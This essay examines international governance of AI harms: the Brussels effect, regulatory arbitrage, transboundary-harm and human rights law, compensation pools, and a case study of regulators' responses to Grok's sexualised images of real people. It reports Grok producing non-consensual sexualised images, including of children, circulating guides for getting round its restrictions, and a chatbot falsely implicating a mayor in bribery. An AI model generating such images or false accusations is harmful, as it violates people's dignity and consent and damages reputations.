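Siegmann and Anderljung, writing before the AI Act passed, expected the effect to be uneven. They thought it particularly likely for medical devices and some systems for managing workers, but less likely for credit scoring and many government uses, where markets are more regional. More recent evidence is mixed. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026), an opinion article, cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mentioned the AI Act in their disclosures had their headquarters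 outside the EU. But a company that mentions the law has not necessarily changed its products for customers outside the EU. The same article reports that some American firms responded to earlier EU rules by redesigning only the services they offered in Europe. If firms repair AI models the same way, the repairs will be separate, and those made for Europe will not reach customers elsewhere.

The EU may also loosen its rules, and countries outside it that rely on the Brussels effect have no vote on whether it does. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?* describes a European Commission proposal to pause the AI Act's implementation and revise some privacy rules. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, replied that this did not go far enough and made relief from steel and aluminium tariffs conditional on further changes. By July 2026 the EU had agreed on a revision that delayed deadlines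 and lightened some duties, especially for smaller firms, according to Transition Pathways' *Europe is already simplifying its AI Act*.

Even a determined regulator in Brussels has little reason to look for faults that don't affect Europeans. If a model's safeguards fail in Swahili, or it sends people in distress in Nairobi to an American crisis line, European tests may never reveal the fault. The Brussels effect is therefore a good substitute for a treaty when the same fault harms Europeans and the provider fixes it for everybody. For other faults, small countries would do better to bargain as a group. The EU may want partners too. ECDPM's *Beyond the 'Brussels effect'* argues that the EU now has to build a coalition with other countries and treat them as equals.

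### Providers that move to laxer countries

If one country tightens its rules, a provider may move to another, taking jobs and tax revenue with it. Governments that fear this may keep their rules looser than they would like. United Nations University's *AI Governance Arbitrage* warns of a race to the bottom, and Lancieri's *AI regulation* says such strategic behaviour by countries and companies is overlooked. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) describes the United States and China as competing for technological supremacy, while countries such as Britain put innovation ahead of regulation to keep their place in the world economy.

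In such a race, one state's choice does change another's outcome. This is because states compete for companies, so it would happen even if each chatbot harmed people in only one country. If two governments both prefer strict rules but would each undercut the other to win a data centre, they are in a prisoners' dilemma, and a binding agreement could leave both better off.

A state can avoid much of the problem by basing its rules on where a product is sold instead of where the company operates. According to the Brussels Times article, the AI Act covers providers outside the EU that sell there, and some whose systems' output is only used there. The most serious breaches can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A provider that moved from Paris to a country with no AI law would still have to comply to keep its French customers.

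*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international system based on market access. An international body would certify countries whose rules met a common standard. Member states would then restrict imports from uncertified countries and withhold AI inputs, such as specialised chips, from them. Developing countries could take part at low cost. These restrictions would make a lax country's offer less attractive, because a provider that accepted it could lose both customers and equipment. They would also change the bargaining. Barrett explains, in discussing trade sanctions, that once enough countries have joined, each of the others prefers to join too, so participation starts to resemble a coordination game.

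Market access is a weaker tool against open-weight models, which anyone can download without the provider selling anything. It also works best for countries with large markets. Ho and colleagues argue that cross-border access to AI could make national regulation ineffective even within a country's own territory. That seems too strong for a hosted chatbot, which a government can usually keep most people from using. But a host state has no direct authority over how a foreign company trains and tests its models. When a provider moves from a home state that inspects this work to one that doesn't, every host state loses the benefit of those inspections. Host states learn little about what happens inside the company by controlling market access alone, so they have an interest in one another's domestic rules.

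### When everyone needs help at once

Countries often promise to help one another in emergencies. Such promises work because disasters usually strike a few places at a time, so many countries can share a small reserve. If the same fault hits all of them at once, the reserve has to cover every country, and sharing it saves nothing.

The promise is also hardest to keep when every country is in trouble. Posner and Sykes assume that states keep agreements because they expect others to retaliate if they don't. If a model failed everywhere at once, it would be hard to punish one government for keeping its doctors at home when every other government had done the same.

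Chatham House cites the disjointed international response to COVID-19. The pandemic is only loosely comparable to one AI model failing in many countries at once, because the virus spread from country to country, but governments did face the same shortage at the same time.

A richer country with spare capacity could still help, and regulators who know one another could arrange it without a treaty. But no country can count on that help, and if governments want a reserve large enough for everyone, each will prefer that others pay for it. Harm that hits many countries at once weakens the case for a pact to lend doctors or spare computers, though it may strengthen the case for paying into a reserve beforehand.

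Unlike hospital beds, knowledge can be shared without being used up. Suppose ten states each have one team of investigators, and tracing a fault takes three teams. Ten different faults would require thirty teams, twenty more than the states have. But if all ten states face the same fault, three teams can trace it and easily send everyone the answer. So even when a common cause leaves no state with doctors to spare, investigating it jointly can take far fewer teams than investigating separate faults.

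### Human rights treaties and the wish to bind one's successors

States sometimes make treaties about harm that does not cross borders. Besides tobacco control, the best-known examples are human rights treaties. If a government tortures its own prisoners, people in neighboring countries may be appalled, but they are usually no less safe.

In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes*, Moravcsik (2000) asks why any government would accept such a treaty. His main case is the European Convention on Human Rights, which was negotiated in 1949 and 1950 and came into force in 1953. It lets people bring claims against their own governments before an international body, and its court's rulings are binding. Governments can also bring cases against one another under most human rights treaties, but they almost never do.

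One theory holds that powerful democracies press such treaties on weaker states, and another that established democracies persuade others by the force of their ideals. Both predict that countries such as Britain would have led the campaign for binding rules. Moravcsik tested this by checking whether governments wanted the court's jurisdiction to be compulsory and whether they would let individuals bring claims. He found that new democracies supported binding rules most strongly. The older democracies preferred declarations and optional commitments, and they sided with dictatorships against binding enforcement.

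Moravcsik's explanation is that governments use treaties to bind their successors. A new democracy may fear that extremists will take power and abolish its citizens' rights. An international court makes that harder and gives the extremists' opponents a clear signal to rally around. In return, the government accepts what Moravcsik calls *sovereignty costs*, such as the risk that foreign judges will overrule its own laws. An old and stable democracy accepts the same sovereignty costs for less protection. Britain, which had no written bill of rights or constitutional court, would have given up more sovereignty than most.

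The evidence comes from one continent just after a war. *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty* argues that earlier tests of this explanation, including Moravcsik's, don't permit firm conclusions because the decisions they examined did not necessarily give an international body real authority. Still, the explanation shows that a treaty can be rational for a government even if all it gets from the other members is help in binding its own country.

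The same motive could apply to AI. A government might require chatbots to pass a medical safety test before they give advice on drugs, but expect the next government to drop the test under pressure from companies or a trading partner. A new majority can repeal the test if only a national law requires it, but if a treaty requires it too, the new government has to break or leave the treaty in public. Such a treaty would hinder changes like the European Union's quick revision of its AI Act.

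Critics of strict regulation would count that as a reason against the treaty, and they have a point, because AI changes so fast that a sensible test in one year may be useless the next. The treaty could instead fix a duty to test and leave the details to a body able to update them. That would reduce the problem but give more power to foreign officials.

A government could want to bind its successors even if nobody abroad used the chatbot. But harm in many countries at once may help it find partners, because many governments will be drafting similar rules at the same time. The most likely members would be governments that favour strict rules and doubt that their successors will keep them. They could promise one another to use the powers they already have over products sold to their own residents. To gain new powers over a foreign provider, they would need its home state to join, and a home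 state that prefers loose rules would not want to bind its successors to strict ones.

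## Does the law on transboundary harm cover a model used abroad?

A home state that won't sign an AI treaty may still have duties towards the countries where people use its companies' models. *Customary* international law, which grows out of what states do because they believe the law requires it, binds them without a treaty. One customary duty, the *no-harm rule*, requires a state to take care that activities on its territory don't seriously harm other states. If the rule covers faulty chatbots, host states already have a claim against the home state, and a treaty would mainly have to settle the details.

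### Smoke and mines

The rule's best-known source is a dispute over fumes that drifted from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, into the American state of Washington. The two governments took the dispute to a tribunal, which in 1938 awarded $78,000 for damage done between 1932 and 1937, according to the environmental law portal InforMEA. In 1941 the tribunal ruled on future harm, holding that no state may use its territory, or let anyone else use it, in a way that causes fumes to injure people or property in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. It had no international cases on air pollution to follow, so it drew on decisions of the US Supreme Court. The tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct even though a private company ran the plant, which matters for AI because most providers are also private companies.

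The other famous case began in 1946, when British warships sailed through Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine, and the *Volage* struck another while towing it. According to the summary published by the International Court of Justice (ICJ), 45 people died and 42 were injured. The Court held that Albania should have told shipping about the minefield and warned the approaching ships. It based this obligation partly on every state's duty not to knowingly let its territory "be used for acts contrary to the rights of other States", in a passage reproduced in IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016).

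The word "knowingly" limits the duty. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), draws two conditions from the judgment. The state must know of the danger, and reasonable action by the state must have a real chance of preventing or reducing the harm. The mere presence of the mines in Albanian waters did not prove that Albania knew about them.

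### What the 2001 articles require

The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, turned the principle into articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. The General Assembly "took note" of them (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), but states had not made them into a treaty by July 2015 (United Nations, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*). The articles are therefore not binding by themselves, but they are the most careful attempt to write down what the duty covers.

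Under Article 1, the articles cover activities that international law does not prohibit and that carry a risk of causing significant transboundary harm "through their physical consequences". The *state of origin* is the state where people plan or carry out the activity, or which has jurisdiction or control over it. If several states could claim jurisdiction, the state where the activity takes place has priority. *Transboundary harm* is harm to people, property or the environment in any other state, whether or not the two share a border.

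*Risk* combines how likely an accident is with how bad it would be, so it covers a small chance of disaster as well as a high chance of something milder. It is judged by what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, so a company can't escape the test by not looking. *Significant* harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial, though it must be a real, measurable setback to something like health, industry or property.

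The state of origin must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent such harm or at least minimise the risk. This is a duty of *due diligence*, meaning that a state that takes those measures has complied even if an accident still happens. It must also keep looking for new dangers, since an earthquake can make a safe reservoir unsafe. States at risk are entitled to consultation but cannot veto the activity.

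AI could meet most of these conditions. The difficult one is "physical consequences", which the International Law Commission added to exclude harm from monetary, social and economic policies. The harm has to follow from a physical quality of the activity through the laws of nature, and not from "an intervening policy decision". The Commission gives the example of a stockpile of weapons. An accidental explosion would be a physical consequence of keeping the stockpile, but a government's later decision to use the weapons in a war would not.

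### Three AI cases

Suppose a chatbot running on servers in the United States tells a patient in Kenya to take ten times the safe dose of a drug. The United States is the state of origin because the computing happens there, and a serious overdose is significant harm to a person in another state. The provider's test results might show that the risk was foreseeable. But the claim probably fails on the requirement of physical consequences. The articles could apply if the data centre drained a river that flows into Mexico, but the overdose results from the meaning of the chatbot's answer and the patient's decision to trust it. Kenya's lawyers could argue that a patient's choice isn't a *policy* decision and that the drug acts on the body by the laws of nature, but the physical danger still comes from the drug rather than the computing.

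Suppose a Kenyan hospital downloads an open-weight American model, runs it on its own servers and gives the same bad advice. The activity and the injury are both in Kenya, and the articles exclude harm that stays in the country where the activity takes place. Kenya could argue that the activity was training the model in the United States, but more decisions then come between the activity and the injury, because the provider published the weights, the hospital chose them and a doctor relied on them. If the hospital also treats patients in Uganda over the internet, Kenya becomes the state of origin for any harm to them. The problem of physical consequences remains in both versions.

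A cyberattack that damages equipment comes closer. Suppose an attacker in one country uses an AI agent to break into a waterworks in another and runs the pumps until they burst. The damage is physical but deliberate, and the articles deal mainly with accidents in dangerous, lawful industries. The Corfu Channel duty fits better, because under it a state that knows attackers are working from its territory should stop them if it can.

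Governments disagree about whether that duty binds them in cyberspace. A United Nations expert group adopted it in 2015 only as a voluntary norm, according to UNIDIR. In 2021 another group added that a state knows enough for the norm to apply if it is aware of the attack or has been notified of it in good faith, and that it need not monitor everything on its networks. The 2021 wording also covers attacks that pass through a country. So if the attacker in this example used an agent hosted in the United States, both the attacker's country and the United States might have to act once somebody told them.

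Some spillover fails the requirement of physical consequences, and some common-mode harm meets it. A fake sexual image made abroad is spillover, but it does no physical damage of the kind the articles require. A faulty driving model that crashed cars in fifty countries would do a lot of physical damage, but the harm would be common-mode, because each country could have kept the model off its roads. The articles would leave many victims of AI spillover without a claim, as they would the patient given the wrong dose.

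The law may become broader. In a 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice called for a "heightened degree of vigilance" and said that due diligence is particularly relevant where private parties carry out most of the activity. Völkerrechtsblog explains that the required standard also rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm. These statements concern the environment, and the opinion is not binding. Still, the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* (2026) predicts that some governments will borrow the court's reasoning for cyberspace, and warns that this would require far more government intrusion into private networks.

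In 2025 the International Law Commission also took up due diligence as a separate topic. Penelope Ridings, who leads that work, has asked whether the Court allowed for a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests. According to the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, the alternative is that due diligence remains a standard of conduct attached to existing duties. A general duty might not require physical consequences, in which case Kenya would have a much better claim over the chatbot.

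### One fault or fifty spillovers?

The distinction between the two harms may seem to depend only on how a case is described. If a company in California trains a model, runs it on American servers and sends bad answers to fifty countries, that is common-mode harm under the test with countries A and B. But one could equally call it fifty spillovers from the United States, like pollution from one smelter drifting into fifty neighbouring countries.

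The 2001 definitions support this objection. They depend on where the activity takes place and where the harm falls, regardless of whether an affected state could have protected itself, and they allow for several affected states. The Corfu Channel case also supports the objection, because Albania had to warn the British ships even though they could have avoided every mine by staying out of the strait. By analogy, a home state that learned of a dangerous fault in a model would owe foreign users a warning, even though their governments had let the model in. The analogy is limited because the Court relied partly on the freedom of ships to pass, and nobody has an equivalent right to use a chatbot safely.

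The reply is that host states let the product in and can exclude it. Nobody in Washington State had agreed to receive the fumes from the Trail smelter, and American officials could not stop them at the border, so the United States needed Canada to act. Kenya's government, by contrast, lets its residents use the chatbot because they benefit from it, and can set conditions or block it. If every injury from an exported product breached the home state's duty, governments would be responsible to one another for ordinary defective goods, such as toasters.

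Despite this reply, the home state may still owe something, because it has the most authority over how the provider trains and tests its models, and the 2001 articles don't treat a victim's ability to protect itself as a defence. The reply is more useful for explaining why Kenya needs a promise from the United States less than the United States needed one from Canada.

Kenya's advantage shrinks if the country depends on the model. If its clinics have built their appointments and patient records around the model, blocking it might hurt more people than the fault does. Kenya's consent also counts for less if the product keeps changing. A government that allowed a chatbot in January has hardly agreed to a faulty update that the provider installs in April without telling anyone.

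A host state may be unable to keep out open-weight copies at all, which puts it in much the same position as Washington. But unlike Canada, the home state can't turn off the source. Its one good opportunity to act is before the provider publishes the weights. Host states would therefore gain more from a promise to test models before release than from a promise to repair faults afterwards.

The reply is weakest for people who never used the model. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, by Ha-Chi Tran, describes an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely implicated in a foreign bribery scandal. The mayor considered suing OpenAI, but the claim did not go ahead. Australia could have protected the mayor's name within the country by blocking ChatGPT, but users elsewhere would still have received the false story, and that part of the harm is spillover.

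A patient whose hospital relies on a bad model may never have used the model, but the patient's own government could have forbidden the hospital to use it. The patient's lack of choice is a good reason for compensation. It doesn't make the country dependent on a foreign government to prevent the harm.

### A duty to regulate under human rights law

Human rights law offers a way around the requirement of physical consequences. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They base this duty on the right to life, which is protected by both human rights treaties and customary law. The right binds states, not companies, but a state must also protect people from private threats. These threats need not be imminent. The United Nations Human Rights Committee refers to "reasonably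 foreseeable threats", and in a case against Australia it considered sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead.

They combine this with the *precautionary principle*, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay when the harm could be irreversible. They argue that the two together require governments to license and supervise dangerous AI development. Human rights law also has a practical advantage because courts and committees already hear complaints under it.

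Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that, on a weaker reading, the precautionary principle allows a government to regulate an uncertain risk but doesn't oblige it to. Some critics object that regulation would sacrifice AI's definite benefits to avoid a speculative harm. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the principle, accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

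Most of this argument doesn't apply to a model that recommends a wrong dose in fifty countries, because that isn't an extinction risk. The argument isn't needed there either, because the danger is plainly foreseeable after the first injuries. The European Court of Human Rights already expects states to make hospitals protect their patients' lives, and it would be a small step to expect the same for medical chatbots. But each government owes that duty to the people in its own country, so fifty governments could fulfil it with separate blocks or safety rules, without promising one another anything.

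A treaty-like duty between states exists only if the home state must also protect users abroad. Druzin and colleagues rely on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which found that a state can be responsible when activities originating in its territory cause significant damage to people outside it. They read this as covering any threat to life that comes from a state's territory. If they are right, the United States owes the Kenyan patient due care whether or not Kenya could have blocked the chatbot, and the "fifty spillovers" description is the right one. However, the court was dealing with environmental damage, which is quite different from harm caused by a chatbot's answer.

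United Nations officials have been urging similar steps. In June 2026 the UN human rights office reported that states must regulate private companies throughout the AI supply chain and cooperate on cross-border risks, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. In September its head, Volker Türk, addressed the Human Rights Council and asked the countries that host AI development to agree on international red lines. The Council can't bind those countries, as The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) points out.

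### Paying the victims

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* looks at how victims of cross-border AI harm could be compensated, since even careful regulation won't prevent every injury and a patient in Nairobi may find it hard to sue a company in California. It defines these harms as those whose "impacts, scale, or causal chains" extend beyond one state and involve people or interests in several. The definition therefore covers both harm that spills over from one country into another ("causal chains") and a single fault that hurts people in many countries through their own use of a model ("scale"). This breadth makes sense for compensation, because injured people need money in either case, but it is less useful for deciding whether governments need commitments from one another.

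One of Tran's examples shows why liability is hard to assign. A firm in South-East Asia builds a medical chatbot on an open model from an American company, and the chatbot gives false information. The local firm's responsibility is fairly clear, but the American company's is unsettled. If the fault is in the original weights, firms in other countries may face the same claims, and a small firm could go bankrupt over a mistake it didn't make and couldn't detect.

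Tran compares several existing institutions without proposing a particular one. The closest match to common-mode harm is the set of no-fault schemes that COVAX, the World Health Organization and UNICEF set up for injuries from COVID-19 vaccines. People in many countries received the same products, and a few had bad reactions to the doses they took. They could claim without proving that the manufacturer was at fault, even in countries with weak courts. But vaccination abroad helps to control a disease that crosses borders, which gave governments a reason to support these schemes that they lack with chatbots. Tran notes that AI is mostly a commercial product, so public money could cover the losses while companies keep the profits.

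The law on nuclear accidents offers a precedent, with compensation in several layers. Under the Paris Convention, as Tran describes it, a reactor's operator is liable without proof of fault. Private insurance provides at least €700 million, the national layer at least another €500 million, and a fund backed by several states at least €300 million. Victims bring their claims against one party, generally in the country where the accident happened.

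Making one party liable would suit a fault in a hosted model, because one provider controls the model. If many firms have altered a model's open weights, it is much harder to say who the operator is. The compensation arrangements would also fit poorly. The three layers total at least €1.5 billion, and if fifty countries shared that minimum equally, each would get €30 million. After a worldwide AI failure, the states that fund the third layer would also be claimants.

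### Why a pool fails when everyone claims

The fifty countries with a 2% yearly risk could form an insurance pool that pays 100 to each country harmed. If their risks are independent, a pool of 400 would run short only about once in 300 years, and each country would have to put in only 8.

If one fault harms all fifty countries, the claims come to 5,000. The pool still has 400, so each country gets back the 8 it put in. To pay in full, the pool would need 100 from every member, which is what each would have had to save without a pool. Members could build up the money by paying 2 a year, but that would take fifty years, and the fault may happen long before then.

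A partly shared risk is harder to detect. If a tenth of each country's risk comes from the common fault, as in the middle column of the earlier table, a pool of 400 runs short about once in 250 years instead of once in 300. Decades of good results would not reveal the difference. But in about half of the years when the pool runs short, all fifty countries would claim and receive 8 each.

A pool can cover losses better if some of its money comes from people the fault doesn't harm. Insurers can pass part of a risk to investors through *catastrophe bonds*, whose buyers earn interest but lose money if the disaster happens. Governments could also make the provider pay, which would give it a reason to test updates more carefully. But they would have to collect the money in advance, because a provider whose model has just failed in fifty countries may be losing customers in all of them.

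## What did governments do when Grok made sexual images of people around the world?

On 29 December 2025 X, Elon Musk's social network, gave users a new way to alter photographs posted there. They could type a short request to Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, and get back a realistic image of the person in a bikini or a sexual pose. Grok posted these images on X, where others could see them. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that X limited the function to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added further restrictions on 14 January.

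Grok usually refused to produce nudity but would put people in revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026) record in *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* that journalists found both women and children in the pictures. Some of the people pictured were private citizens and others were famous, including the First Lady of the United States.

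This was mainly common-mode harm, caused by one missing safeguard in a tool that people in many countries used.

### How many images Grok made

Accounts of the case repeatedly cite two figures, 6,700 images an hour and 23,000 images of children. The figures come from different researchers, who counted different things.

The hourly figure comes from Genevieve Oh, who studies social media and deepfakes. Oh analysed the pictures that Grok's account posted on X over 24 hours and identified about 6,700 an hour as sexually suggestive or "nudifying", according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). A longer version of the story, The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), dates the count to 5–6 January and adds that the other leading websites for such pictures averaged 79 an hour. Oh's rate comes to about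 160,000 images in the day, but the count covers only one day at the height of the craze, and many "sexually suggestive" pictures would be legal in most countries. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* repeats the figure with small changes, dating the count to late December and treating the average as a maximum.

The figure of 23,000 comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit group that researches online harm. The CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced between 29 December and 8 January and found 101 sexualised images of children, according to a New York Times article preserved in a record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). Of the sampled images, 12,995 were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Grok had made about 4.6 million images in those eleven days,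 or about 230 for each image in the sample. Multiplying the sample counts by 230 gives roughly 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 showed children.

Because the sample contained only 101 such images, the true number could easily be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through sampling error alone. The CCDH also relied partly on AI to classify the images, which adds further uncertainty. The figure of 23,000 is therefore the middle of a range, although *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives it as a minimum.

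The New York Times also analysed 525,000 images that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January. It used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Decoder cites the newspaper and the CCDH for a total of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 8,300 an hour. The CCDH's own estimate works out at about 11,400 an hour for men, women and children together. These counts differ in their dates and definitions, but they all run to thousands of images an hour. We can't tell from them how many of the images were illegal, because we can't tell from a finished picture whether the person in it had agreed.

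### The first responses

Governments began to act within days. The table combines the record that Hendrix and Jahangir kept until 16 January with later steps that Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, described in February.

| Date (2026) | Who | Step | Legal basis or stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | Paris prosecutors | Confirm that they will investigate sexual deepfakes made with Grok | Criminal law |
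| 3 January | India's IT ministry | Sends X a notice demanding a report on what it has done to stop such content | Information Technology Act 2000 and the 2021 rules for online intermediaries |
| 5 January | Ofcom | Demands an explanation from X by 9 January | Online Safety Act 2023 |
| Early January | eSafety, Australia | Investigates complaints, mostly about images of adults | Online Safety Act 2021 |
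| 8 January | European Commission | Orders X to keep documents about Grok until the end of 2026 | Digital Services Act |
| 9 January | X | Limits the function to paying users | Company decision |
| 9 January | Three US senators | Ask Apple and Google to enforce the terms of their app stores | None; a request |
| 10 January | Indonesia | Blocks Grok temporarily | Human rights, dignity and security of citizens |
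| 11 January | Malaysia | Restricts access to Grok temporarily | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, section 233, on obscene and offensive content |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Opens a formal investigation of X | Online Safety Act 2023 |
| 12 January | IDEC, a Brazilian consumer institute | Asks the federal government to suspend Grok | Consumer protection |
| 14 January | California | Governor asks the attorney general to investigate xAI | State law |
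| 14 January | X | Stops Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes | Company decision |
| 15 January | Canada's privacy commissioner | Extends an existing investigation of X to xAI | Privacy law |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opens a formal investigation | Digital Services Act |
| 3 February | Britain's Information Commissioner's Office | Opens an investigation of X and xAI | Data protection law |

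These authorities all relied on existing laws, but the laws had different aims. Malaysia's law prohibits obscene or grossly offensive content, whether or not anyone pictured objects. Canada's commissioner was concerned with the use of people's personal data without their consent. In Britain, Ofcom asked whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of illegal images spreading on its platform.

Governments also differed over how far to go. Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia said its restriction would last until X had effective safeguards, particularly for women and children. Two days later Malaysia announced legal action against X and xAI. Canada's AI minister said the country was not considering a ban on X. Ireland's communications minister broke with other members of the government by blaming the users who had asked for the images. India's government was not fully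 satisfied with X's first reply and was likely to ask for a more detailed plan.

The United States, where the companies are based, was slower to respond, though California did more than the federal government. By mid-January no federal regulator had officially responded, although the Justice Department said it would prosecute people who made or possessed sexual images of children. Senator Ted Cruz, who sponsored the 2025 Take It Down Act, said the images violated it but welcomed X's promise to deal with them.

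X's two restrictions came soon after this pressure. It began charging for the function on the day Ofcom's deadline ran out, the same day the senators wrote to Apple and Google. It blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes four days after Indonesia's block and two days after Ofcom opened its formal investigation. The timing suggests that the pressure worked, but doesn't show whose pressure mattered. X may have cared more about losing its place in the app stores, or about the bad publicity, than about losing users in Indonesia.

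### The investigations a year later

By the autumn the legal cases had progressed much less than the company's own response. Ofcom's investigation was still open on 14 October, with no finding against X and no fine, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The Commission had still not decided its case by 3 December, Vergnolle writes.

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases can ask a court to have the service blocked in Britain. It has used its powers to demand documents from X. Digital Policy Alert records that it also planned to test X and Grok in February and March with its own accounts. The investigation found that some accounts could see pornography without proving that their owners were adults, a fault that had little to do with the original reports. X fixed this, and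 in October Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of the case to concentrate on illegal content.

British law has a more important gap. The Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content with one another, so it applies to Grok's pictures on X. It generally doesn't apply when a chatbot makes a picture for one person without searching the internet, unless the picture is pornographic or other users can see it. Ofcom therefore concluded that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in Grok's separate service, only whether xAI checked the ages of people using that service for pornography. The Information Commissioner's Office can investigate more broadly, because it can examine how X and xAI used personal data in developing and running Grok. Since 6 February it has also been unlawful in Britain to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or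 to ask for one.

In the European Union, the case depends on what X should have foreseen. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to look for serious risks in their own services and reduce them. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three published annual risk reports. In one report, X described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. On Vergnolle's reading of the law, X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough connected to it. If the Commission accepts the omission, other platforms could leave their riskiest products out of their reports. Vergnolle also writes that the American government has put intense pressure on European regulators to enforce the act less.

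The EU fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for earlier breaches, so the fine is not evidence that Europe has punished anyone for the Grok images. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that in July the EU accepted X's proposals for correcting those breaches.

In France, prosecutors came to suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value, according to a March 2026 Le Monde article that Vergnolle cites. Vergnolle also points to lawsuits alleging that xAI trained Grok on abuse images and left out standard industry safeguards. When SpaceX, which now owns xAI, prepared to sell shares to the public, it estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

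X's restrictions had not solved the problem either. According to Clubic, a Wired investigation in June found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website, while guides to getting round the restrictions circulated openly. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok would still make sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented.

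### Blocking images country by country

According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X stopped Grok worldwide from altering photographs to show real people in revealing clothes, but stopped it from generating new images of that kind only where they are illegal.

In the terms of the ten-state example, the worldwide restriction is a shared remedy, because a country whose government did nothing in January got the same filter as Britain or Malaysia. The local restriction is a separate repair, which a country gets only if its law already prohibits the images and X recognises this. Both restrictions are filters around the model, so X could have limited the worldwide one to a few countries too.

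Local filters usually depend on where the user is, not where the person in the picture lives. If a user in a country that permits these images asks Grok for one of a woman in Britain, the British filter does not protect her. In this part of the case, the harm crosses borders. Indonesia's national block likewise could not protect people in Indonesia from users abroad.

The published counts sorted the images by what they showed, so they don't measure the size of this spillover. It was probably not trivial, because actresses and politicians are known far beyond their own countries and any photograph on X is available to people abroad. But someone who wants to humiliate a classmate or former partner will often live nearby.

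Local filters can also make enforcement harder. Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, explains in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that Ofcom can start seeking a court order to block a site only while the site is breaking the rules. A site that shuts out British users is no longer in breach, even though it could let them back in the next day. Griffiths suggests that Parliament allow orders in advance for such cases. Griffiths adds that fines are hard to collect from foreign sites with no assets in Britain. That is presumably less of a problem with X, a large company that wants to keep its British users, than with a small website that exists only to undress people in photos.

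### What the authorities did together

On 23 February 2026, 61 data protection authorities issued a joint statement in response to AI-generated images of real people. Like the Bletchley Declaration, the statement creates no legal duties between states. It also gives the authorities no new powers, because those come from each country's legislation. Regulators usually can't commit their governments to a treaty.

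The statement may still have had some effect. Most privacy laws treat a photograph of an identifiable person as personal data, so authorities in many countries could start from similar principles even though their criminal laws on sexual images differ. A company warned jointly by 61 regulators also has less reason to hope that the complaint is limited to one country. But each authority that wanted documents from X or xAI still had to demand them under its own law.

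The investigations in the table began separately. Ofcom said it was working closely with the Information Commissioner's Office and others, but those two British bodies have different powers and opened different cases. The Commission's investigation came closest to a shared one, because it covers X's conduct throughout the EU. Ireland's media regulator said it was dealing with Grok through the Commission. The 27 member states therefore do not need to investigate the same platform separately, but this arrangement depends on EU law that they had agreed on before anyone could use Grok in this way.

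### The European ban on nudification tools

The EU has since gone beyond its existing law by banning *nudification* tools, which are AI systems that make a picture of a real person look naked or sexual. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It is part of a law meant mainly to simplify the AI Act. The Commission's proposal of November 2025, a few weeks before the Grok images, did not include the ban. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

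The ban, as described in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. Companies may not sell or supply such systems, and people may not use them for these purposes. Breaches carry the AI Act's highest fines, with a lower cap for small and medium-sized companies.

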